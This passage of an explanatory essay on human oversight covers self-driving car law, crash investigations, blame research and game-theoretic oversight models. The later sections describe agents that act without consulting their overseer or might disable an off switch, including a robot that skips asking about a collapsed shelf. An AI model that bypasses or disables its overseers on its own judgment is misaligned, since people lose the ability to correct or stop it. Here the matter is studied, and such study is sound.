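Her immunity ends if the car has issued a transition demand and the time to respond has run out, unless the offence results from the car breaking certain conditions of its authorization. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if she has chosen to leave the car. She also loses it if she deliberately tampered with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorized. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that her time to respond hadn't run out.

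The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended this immunity in a 2022 joint report. They thought it unfair to tell people they needn't watch the road and then prosecute them for failing to notice something on it. They also drew on evidence that people are bad at monitoring a task they aren't doing themselves.

Someone still has the duty despite the immunity. To count as self-driving, the car must be able to travel "safely and legally". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorized vehicle must have a company or other body responsible for how it drives, called the "authorised self-driving entity", according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. That entity is therefore responsible for making sure the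 car obeys the officer, and it can train the software to recognize police signals before the car goes on sale.

But the Act gives the user-in-charge a legal reason to leave the car alone, because she answers for her own driving once she takes the wheel. Suppose the car is already heading for the closed lane and she swerves toward the exit. If an offence results partly from her swerve, she can lose her immunity even though the car created the danger. The court would ask whether she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could reasonably have done in the circumstances, so it could allow for how little time she had. It wouldn't assess her driving if she had done nothing.

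Discouraging hasty interventions is often right, because the human overseer may not know what the car has already detected. But here she has information that the car lacks, and the law doesn't ask her to use it. The German rule does, but it leaves unclear what counts as obvious. Neither rule is likely to save many cars from such mistakes, because people who expect the car to react may do nothing, as some drivers did in the Volvo experiments.

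A compromise would be to free the user from watching but require her to act on a serious danger she notices, if she can do so safely. This would be fairer to someone who was allowed to read during the drive. It would be hard to enforce, though, because only she knows what she noticed, and she would have a reason to deny seeing anything.

The immunity was not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act. The government was aiming for full implementation in 2027, according to Carrilho (2026).

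### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes their two forms, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles.

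The rules take two forms, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different UN agreements. The UN Regulation can't take effect before the end of 2026, since countries have six months to object to it. Countries that follow the Global Technical Regulation have to write it into their own law. Canada is one of them, and Bennett Jones expects it to update its standards in the coming years.

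Under the January draft, the system performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving while it is active (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). That includes responding to the officer. The rules also require the manufacturer to run a safety management system and to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

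A safety case suits hazards like the officer's signal, since no regulator could list every gesture that police use around the world. The manufacturer can show how often its cars recognize such signals and what they do when recognition is uncertain. But the safety case covers only the hazards the manufacturer has identified. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they should be considered a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

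### When engineers count on the driver

Safety cases for ordinary cars rely heavily on the driver. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, makes this explicit through "controllability", the ability of people in danger to react correctly and in time to avoid harm. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, summarize the standard's model of risk:

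R = F(f, C, S)

Risk R depends on how often the hazardous event occurs (f), how controllable it is (C) and how severe the harm would be (S). Engineers use ratings for these factors to decide how rigorously they must develop a component. The strictness rises from level A to level D. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, controllability alone changes the requirement:

| Share of drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability class | Required level |
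|---|---|---|
| At least 99 percent | C1 | B |
| 90 to 99 percent | C2 | C |
| Less than 90 percent | C3 | D |

For example, if a fault makes the steering pull gently to one side, nearly every attentive driver can hold the car straight. The engineers can then meet a less demanding requirement because they are counting on the driver to prevent the accident. If a quarter of drivers would leave the road because they weren't holding the wheel, the same fault would fall under the strictest requirement.

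Monkhouse and colleagues explain that this approach has assumed that the driver is part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. The assumption goes back to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which required every moving vehicle to have a driver. A 2022 amendment allowed automated driving systems to satisfy this requirement if they comply with certain technical and national rules.

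Automation weakens the assumption that a supervising driver is as capable as one who is driving. In the Volvo experiments, only 72 percent of the drivers without automatic braking avoided the obstacle, well below the 90 percent needed for class C2. One staged emergency isn't enough to rate a whole system, but the result shows that relying on this assumption would be risky.

Engineers have often made faulty functions safe by switching them off until someone repairs them. This works for cruise control because the driver is already steering and can press the pedal herself. It works less well for a Level 3 system, because the user may be reading when the system switches itself off, which would leave nobody driving.

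The officer's signal also falls outside ISO 26262, because nothing in the car has broken. The software just can't interpret the gesture. In 2019, ISO published a specification for this type of problem, called "safety of the intended functionality", which became a full standard in 2022. Engineers using it look for events that could trigger a hazard even when everything is working. Monkhouse and colleagues note that the 2019 version focused on systems that need a vigilant driver and proposed the same risk ratings as ISO 26262. That version therefore also kept the assumption about the driver.

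Engineers traditionally rate controllability through what Monkhouse and colleagues call "energetic discussions" about what drivers would probably do. Monkhouse and colleagues propose a diagram to make these discussions more systematic. It separates driving into planning the route, manoeuvring over the next few seconds, and operating the controls. It also shows where the driver's or the machine's picture of the world could be wrong. While building the diagram, they noticed how differently a human and a machine would perceive the same scene, and suggested that this difference might reveal dangers when control is shared or handed over.

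In the officer's case, an analyst could ask how the human and the car would each interpret a raised arm. The diagram doesn't show how likely either is to misinterpret it. Monkhouse and colleagues applied the diagram to three driver assistance systems and concluded that it still needs an accompanying method to be an effective tool.

For a Level 3 car, the safest approach is to count on the driver only for what the law and the instructions require of her. Suppose the car detects that it needs help with 90 percent of police signals, and 95 percent of drivers respond to its request in time. Together they handle about 86 percent of the signals. The car's fallback manoeuvre can cover some of the cases where the driver doesn't respond. For the 10 percent of signals where the car doesn't detect a problem, the engineers should not count on the driver happening to look up.

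### Remote staff who answer questions

A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can take over. The company's remote staff can help, but they usually don't watch each car continuously. SAE distinguishes two jobs they might do. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance and has to detect and respond to hazards as any driver would. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. The car still does all the driving, so it keeps the duty to avoid a collision.

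In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. She interprets the images better than the software does, but she can't see anything the cameras miss, so both may misjudge a bag with a brick inside.

She can help with the police officer in the same way if the car requests it. If the car detects someone waving in the road but can't interpret the gesture, it can stop and send her the video. She recognizes the signal and gives the car a path to the exit. But if the car classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian at the roadside, it won't request help, and she will probably be looking at another car.

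German law sets out this relationship in detail. A driverless car must have a "Technische Aufsicht", or technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch the driving system off. The car must be able to drive without her watching it continuously. When it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, the law prescribes several steps:

1. The car stops in as safe a place as possible and turns on its hazard lights.
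2. It proposes ways to continue and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. She approves a manoeuvre if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic.

The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre herself. The car must check it and refuse to carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

These steps would work well if the officer waved traffic onto a closed hard shoulder. The car would recognize the closure, stop, and let the supervisor interpret the officer's signal. If the supervisor sent the car toward a firefighter she hadn't noticed, the car would have to refuse. Each party can catch some of the other's mistakes, but their checks aren't independent, because both rely largely on the car's sensors.

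The supervisor's duties start with a signal from the car. She must assess a manoeuvre when the car requests it, switch off the driving system when the car signals that she needs to, and evaluate the car's reports about its own condition. The Act doesn't require her to search for hazards that the car has missed. If the car drives past the officer without detecting a problem, the duty to prevent that falls at earlier stages, when the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and declare that the car can follow the traffic rules, and an authority must approve the area where it operates.

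The UK also relies on organizations when a vehicle has no user-in-charge. SHMA explains that such a vehicle must have a licensed operator to oversee it, in addition to the entity responsible for how it drives.

### How delay limits remote help

A remote assistant's answer arrives late because the video and the reply take time to travel and she needs time to understand the scene. At 50 km/h, a car covers 7 metres during a half-second transmission delay. If she also needs 10 seconds to look and decide, it covers another 139 metres. She is therefore far too slow to prevent a collision with an officer who steps into the road. The car has to avoid him by itself and use the assistant to find out what to do next.

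Transmission delay matters more for a remote driver, since it adds to her reaction time whenever she brakes. Germany has allowed remote driving under a separate ordinance since 2025. German law requires owners of driverless cars to record data such as the connection's delay and bandwidth. If the connection breaks, the driverless car must bring itself to a safe stop.

Stopping gives the assistant time, but it can also create a hazard if the car blocks a lane or an ambulance. This happened on a large scale in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out many traffic lights and driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

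In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That may be enough on a normal day, when the cars need help at different times. But if 1,000 cars requested help within five minutes and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants could answer only 700 of them in those five minutes. A company that plans its staffing around the average number of requests will have too few people when one event causes many cars to need help at once.

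Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Similarly, if the police sent road closures to the car's software, the car could leave at the exit even if it couldn't interpret the officer's signal.

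## Who is held responsible when neither avoids the hazard?

Rules made in advance can give the duty to avoid a hazard to a manufacturer, a driver or a remote supervisor. If none of them avoids the hazard and someone gets hurt, other people decide who is responsible, and they might not follow the original division. A prosecutor looks for a crime by an identifiable person or company. A jury in a civil case can divide the responsibility and make each party pay.

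Two American crashes had different legal results, although in both the person in the driver's seat had a clear duty to watch the road and was busy with a phone. An Arizona court convicted the human, while a Florida jury ordered the carmaker to pay $243 million.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was following a fixed route through Tempe, Arizona, with its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

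| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classifies her as a vehicle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
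| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its own lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, recognizes an emergency and holds back from braking | Looking down |
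| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The car had more than five seconds of data about Herzberg, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen this problem, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

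Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If, after that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. Uber set these limits because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

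The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber designed the car to turn both off while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

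Withholding an automatic action can make sense if someone else is likely to respond in time. Uber relied on the operator to respond, so it was important to know whether she was watching.

### What the investigators found about each party

Vasquez was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't.

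Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez could therefore have noticed the hazard with reasonable effort. She also had the power to stop the car and knew that watching the road was her job.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

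Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash.

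The NTSB listed two other factors in the crash. Herzberg decided to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's oversight was insufficient. The state did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing a self-driving car with a person inside.

Uber could have adopted many of the remedies itself. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two people on board, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the software no longer waited before braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is not independent evidence, since Uber was testing its own product, but it supports the view that Uber could have made the car much safer before the crash. That would make Uber a strong candidate for the cheapest cost avoider.

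NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg thought the managers had become complacent too. In his concurring statement, he wrote that they had dropped the second person because everything was going so well, and he called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

### Who faced punishment

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

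Uber was not prosecuted. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case said she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury compared its share of the responsibility with the operator's. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and the company closed its Tempe operations.

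The NTSB's findings could not have settled who was legally responsible. The agency doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. An investigator can name the operator's distraction as the probable cause without implying that she deserves most of the blame.

Luck also influenced the punishment. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy. It fired nine of them and retrained the rest. They had neglected the same duty as Vasquez, but she got a criminal record because somebody was crossing the road when she neglected it. Although an overseer's assigned duty lasts the whole shift, the blame for neglecting it usually depends on whether someone is hurt.

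### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he suffered severe injuries (The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026)).

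Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road throughout. If he had looked up, he could have seen a stop sign, a flashing red light and the end of the road. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash had "nothing to do with" Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it. The company also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

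Benavides's family and Angulo concentrated on what Tesla had led McGee to expect. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic but let drivers use it elsewhere, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, exaggerated what it could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and thought the car would brake for something in front of it. Drivers in the Volvo experiments made the same mistake, although they were mostly looking at the road.

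Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had to decide whether the main claims should reach a jury, and she held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case with a third-party victim. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot and had no part in supervising it.

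In August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla (Marquette University Law School (2025)). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts that Tesla was ordered to pay:

- $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate
- $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage similar conduct

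The $42.6 million in compensatory damages against Tesla is 33 percent of about $129 million, so the company did not have to pay the share of McGee, the driver, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. More than four-fifths of the total award against Tesla was punitive damages. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, but the size of the award suggests that it also strongly disapproved of Tesla's conduct.

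Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that Tesla had no duty to warn him but had given extensive warnings. It also objected to the jury hearing Musk's statements. In February 2026, Judge Bloom let the verdict stand. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

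Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs replied that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the collision. The court had not yet ruled.

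Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it. Even if Tesla won only on that point, the total would fall to about $170 million.

### How people divide the blame

Jurors may judge humans and machines differently even when both make the same mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), using short stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. Each car with shared control had a main driver and a secondary driver who could override the main one, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

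In a "bad intervention", the main driver correctly stayed on course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver headed toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The researchers combined the blame and causation ratings because the two did not differ significantly. They also combined ratings of the machine with ratings of the company that made it.

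The first study compared cars with every combination of human and machine drivers, and its analysis included 786 people. The second compared shared control with an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one, and its analysis of shared control included 382 people. The average ratings below, out of 100, come from the second study's statistical model.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
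|---|---|---|
| The human drove correctly, and the machine swerved into the pedestrian | 24 | 78 |
| The machine drove correctly, and the human swerved into the pedestrian | 83 | 22 |
| The human drove toward the pedestrian, and the machine did nothing | 73 | 49 |
| The machine drove toward the pedestrian, and the human did nothing | 70 | 60 |

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. After a missed intervention, they blamed the human more than the machine, whichever role the human had.

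This was not because they generally excused machines. Participants' blame for the machine and its maker averaged 76 when a fully autonomous car hit the pedestrian, compared with 60 when a machine made the same error with a human supervisor who did nothing. Participants didn't rate the machine as less competent than the human, so low expectations don't seem to explain the difference.

A third study, with 586 people in its analysis, found no such difference. In its stories, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so the result may not apply to ordinary accidents.

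Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may react too weakly to faulty automation in cars with shared control, and that federal laws, rather than lawsuits, may be needed to regulate the safety of these cars. They support this with the public reaction to a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, when an unfounded rumour spread that the driver had been watching a film. One crash is weak evidence about how people react in general. Real jurors also hear days of testimony about design and marketing, which the study's short stories left out.

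The Benavides jury assigned the driver, McGee, more of the blame than Tesla, which is consistent with these experiments. But McGee was looking for a phone while his car sped toward the end of a road, so jurors had good reason to blame him more even without a bias in favor of machines.

This difference in blame between bad and missed interventions could also influence designers. People will probably blame the machine if a car brakes unnecessarily and causes a death, but a human supervisor will take much of the blame if the car fails to brake. A company that wants to protect its reputation may therefore design its machine to intervene too rarely. Uber's design had the same weakness, although the company said it was worried about false alarms, and nothing in the NTSB report suggests that it was trying to shift blame.

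### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human in an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

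One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room suggested it was closed. The operators made the accident worse by cutting the flow of cooling water, and early accounts focused on their errors. The operators were closest to the controls, but the designers had decided what information the control room would display.

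*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) raises a different worry, that reckless AI agents might create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for the harm. A moral crumple zone fills such a gap by placing blame on the wrong person, or on one person when several should share it.

Elish's claim fits a crash only if the human had little control and took more than a fair share of the blame. Both crashes should be tested against each condition.

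The first part fits the Tempe case poorly. Vasquez could see the road and stop the car, but she chose to watch a television show. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help her, but she wouldn't have needed it if she had been looking ahead. She did have little control over how the job was set up, since Uber had removed her colleague and left her alone with a monotonous task that people are known to do badly. The second part fits better, because Vasquez was the only party convicted of a crime, although the NTSB found that several of Uber's decisions had contributed to the death.

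McGee had even more control in Florida, because he owned the car, chose when to use Autopilot and was pressing the accelerator. He also received two-thirds of the responsibility. But Tesla still faced paying much more than its share of the compensation, so even if McGee acted as a crumple zone, he did little to protect the company.

The contrast comes partly from the type of case. Vasquez faced a criminal charge, and prosecutors had video of her looking away and a simple account of what she had done wrong. It is harder to prove that a company committed a crime through many small decisions. The Florida plaintiffs were seeking money, so they had reason to pursue a wealthy manufacturer, and their case gave them access to evidence about its design choices. If Uber had not settled, a civil jury might have made it pay heavily too.

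These cases show that one person's clear failure can coexist with serious failures by the company that relied on her, but neither shows that the human was innocent. Vasquez could have prevented the crash, so a low score on Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility would not have excused her.

### Would leniency make overseers careless?

If courts routinely excused overseers because monitoring is hard, overseers would have less reason to try. This objection is strongest when the overseer doesn't share the danger. A pilot who fails to see another aircraft may die in the collision, but Vasquez was unhurt, and someone who supervises robots from an office is in no physical danger. The threat of punishment gives such overseers a reason to protect strangers.

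The threat of punishment after a crash may be too remote to keep an operator attentive. Suppose watching a show on her phone is worth $5 to her on each trip. If this has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, and she would consider the punishment as bad as losing $1 million, the expected penalty is only $1, so she has a selfish reason to watch. If her employer instead checks video of her from one trip in 20 and fines her $1,000 for using a phone, the expected penalty is $50. Frequent checks with modest penalties can therefore deter her better than a severe punishment she is unlikely to face.

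Vasquez could already have been fired for using her phone and prosecuted if someone died, but neither threat kept her eyes on the road. Uber later installed a camera system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to the operator's supervisor. An employer that monitors operators this way can be lenient about honest mistakes and still be strict about watching television.

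Harsh blame can also push an overseer toward the wrong choice. In Awad and colleagues' second study, a human who wrongly took over scored 83, compared with 70 for one who wrongly did nothing. An operator who is unsure whether the machine has made a mistake might therefore leave it alone to protect herself. The experiments measured how people judge others, not how often overseers reason this way.

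Leniency makes most sense where the overseer's duty is small. The UK's immunity for a user-in-charge doesn't reward neglect, because she has no legal duty to watch the road. Giving the same immunity to a Level 2 driver or a test operator would remove a penalty for neglect, even though other people would still depend on her attention.

Manufacturers also need a reason to be careful. An association of product makers told the appeals court that the Tesla verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups' members have money at stake, but the verdict's figures also help explain the disagreement.

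Suppose a safeguard would cost Tesla $80 million and prevent one crash like the one in Key Largo. It would be worth buying, because the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. But a company that expected to pay only a third of those losses, or $42.6 million, would save money by not buying it. Punitive damages raise the company's total to $243 million, so buying the safeguard would save it money. But they could also lead a company to spend more on preventing a crash than the crash's total losses, or to withdraw a feature that prevents more harm than it causes.

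## What should an AI agent do about a hazard its overseer cannot see?

In the warehouse example, a good decision about the bent shelf bracket takes both the robot's facts and the operator's values. The robot has measured the bend, which the operator can't see, but only the operator knows how much a delay would matter or how badly she wants to protect the stock. Assigning blame after the event doesn't solve this problem.

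Researchers have studied such cases with game theory. They give each outcome a score and work out what each party should do when the outcome depends on both parties' choices. In these models, a robot "knows" a fact if it has the information, and it "prefers" the action with the highest expected score.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act without consulting her, announce its plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for her. She knows what that is, but the robot is uncertain.

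Suppose a robot's plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its overseer 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10. If the robot acts at once, she gains 2 points on average. If it switches itself off, she gains 0. If it waits for her decision, she gains 6 on average, because she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better if the plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

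If the human decided wrongly more than 40 percent of the time, the robot in this example would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn that a robot with too much confidence in its own estimates is hard to correct, while one with too little is ineffective. They assume that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide by itself.

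The warehouse operator reasons far better than a toddler, but she has no information about the bracket. The basic game doesn't cover her case, because the human in it already knows whether the plan is good or bad.

### When each party has part of the information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. Both parties still want the same outcome, but each observes only part of the situation. In one example, an assistant program has code for deleting a user's files. The user can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can see which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

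| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. They do better, averaging 1.75 points, if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. So even a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes has a reason not to consult a perfectly rational user.

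But they could do better still if the assistant told the user which code it had. She could then approve only code that matched her computer, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. Even without messages, a party that already has all the other's relevant information can do the same. These results make perception-based allocation precise, but they don't cover the bracket, where the robot and the operator each have information the other lacks.

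Smaller improvements in information have less predictable effects. They never lower the best score the two can reach together, but they can make the assistant ask less, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well oversight works. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, it should ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average score rises from 1 to 1.33.

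The best strategies also require the user to draw the right conclusion from being asked. In the first example, she can infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. Garber and colleagues found that if she ignores such clues, giving her more information can make the results worse.

### Learning when to ask

Both off-switch games cover a single decision and ignore the demands on the human's time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a series of decisions, with penalties for asking and checking. At each step, an AI agent either goes ahead with its plan or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can change or stop the plan only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati excluded other interventions to represent work in which forcing the agent to stop is impractical or impossible.

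Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by going ahead instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose. It has two conditions:

- There is a shared score that moves with both parties' interests. Whenever one party changes its behaviour, its own result changes by exactly as much as the shared score.
- The rest of the human's result, which the shared score leaves out, doesn't get worse when the agent asks less.

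The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is true by definition. For that case, Overman and Bayati add a result about a reward that penalizes unsafe actions, asking, and checking. If the agent and the human have any safe way of working together, they have one that keeps the penalties for asking and checking as low as safety allows.

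One experiment tested whether agents could learn when to consult a human, using 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools, for example by giving guests access to a smart lock. It trained two language models, one as the agent and one in place of the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. But in these scenarios a step always became safe if the agent asked and the model standing in for the human checked. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn when to consult each other, but not that a person would recognize the hazard when the agent asked.

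### A request that the operator would ignore

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the same choices but gives each party private information. The robot knows whether its plan is safe, and the human knows what she values. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast, long-reach grasp of an item on the top shelf. Its sensors reveal whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't tell from the floor.

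| Result of the grasp | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the shelf is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 percent | 70 percent |
| The item drops | −700 | 0 percent | 20 percent |
| A normal pick | 0 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| A faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15 percent | 0 percent |
| A pick that is 30 percent faster | +500 | 80 percent | 0 percent |

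On average, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is bad. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the shelf is bad. She therefore expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot go ahead.

Now suppose the shelf is bad. The robot could ask the operator, with a penalty of 100 points for the time and attention this takes. But if she sees the request as routine, her estimate stays at +49 and she approves the grasp. The robot can predict this, so it expects asking to lose 100 points without changing her decision. It goes ahead without asking, and there is a 90 percent chance that the stack topples or the item drops.

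The operator would stop the grasp if she thought the chance of a bad shelf, q, was high enough to make its expected value negative:

430 × (1 − q) − 840 × q < 0, or q > 430 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.34

Her estimate of 30 percent is just below this threshold. If she had thought slightly worse of the robot's proposals, she would have stopped the grasp when asked, and the robot would have had a reason to ask. A good safety record can therefore make things worse by lowering her estimate, which makes her less likely to act on a request.

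### Making a request count as a warning

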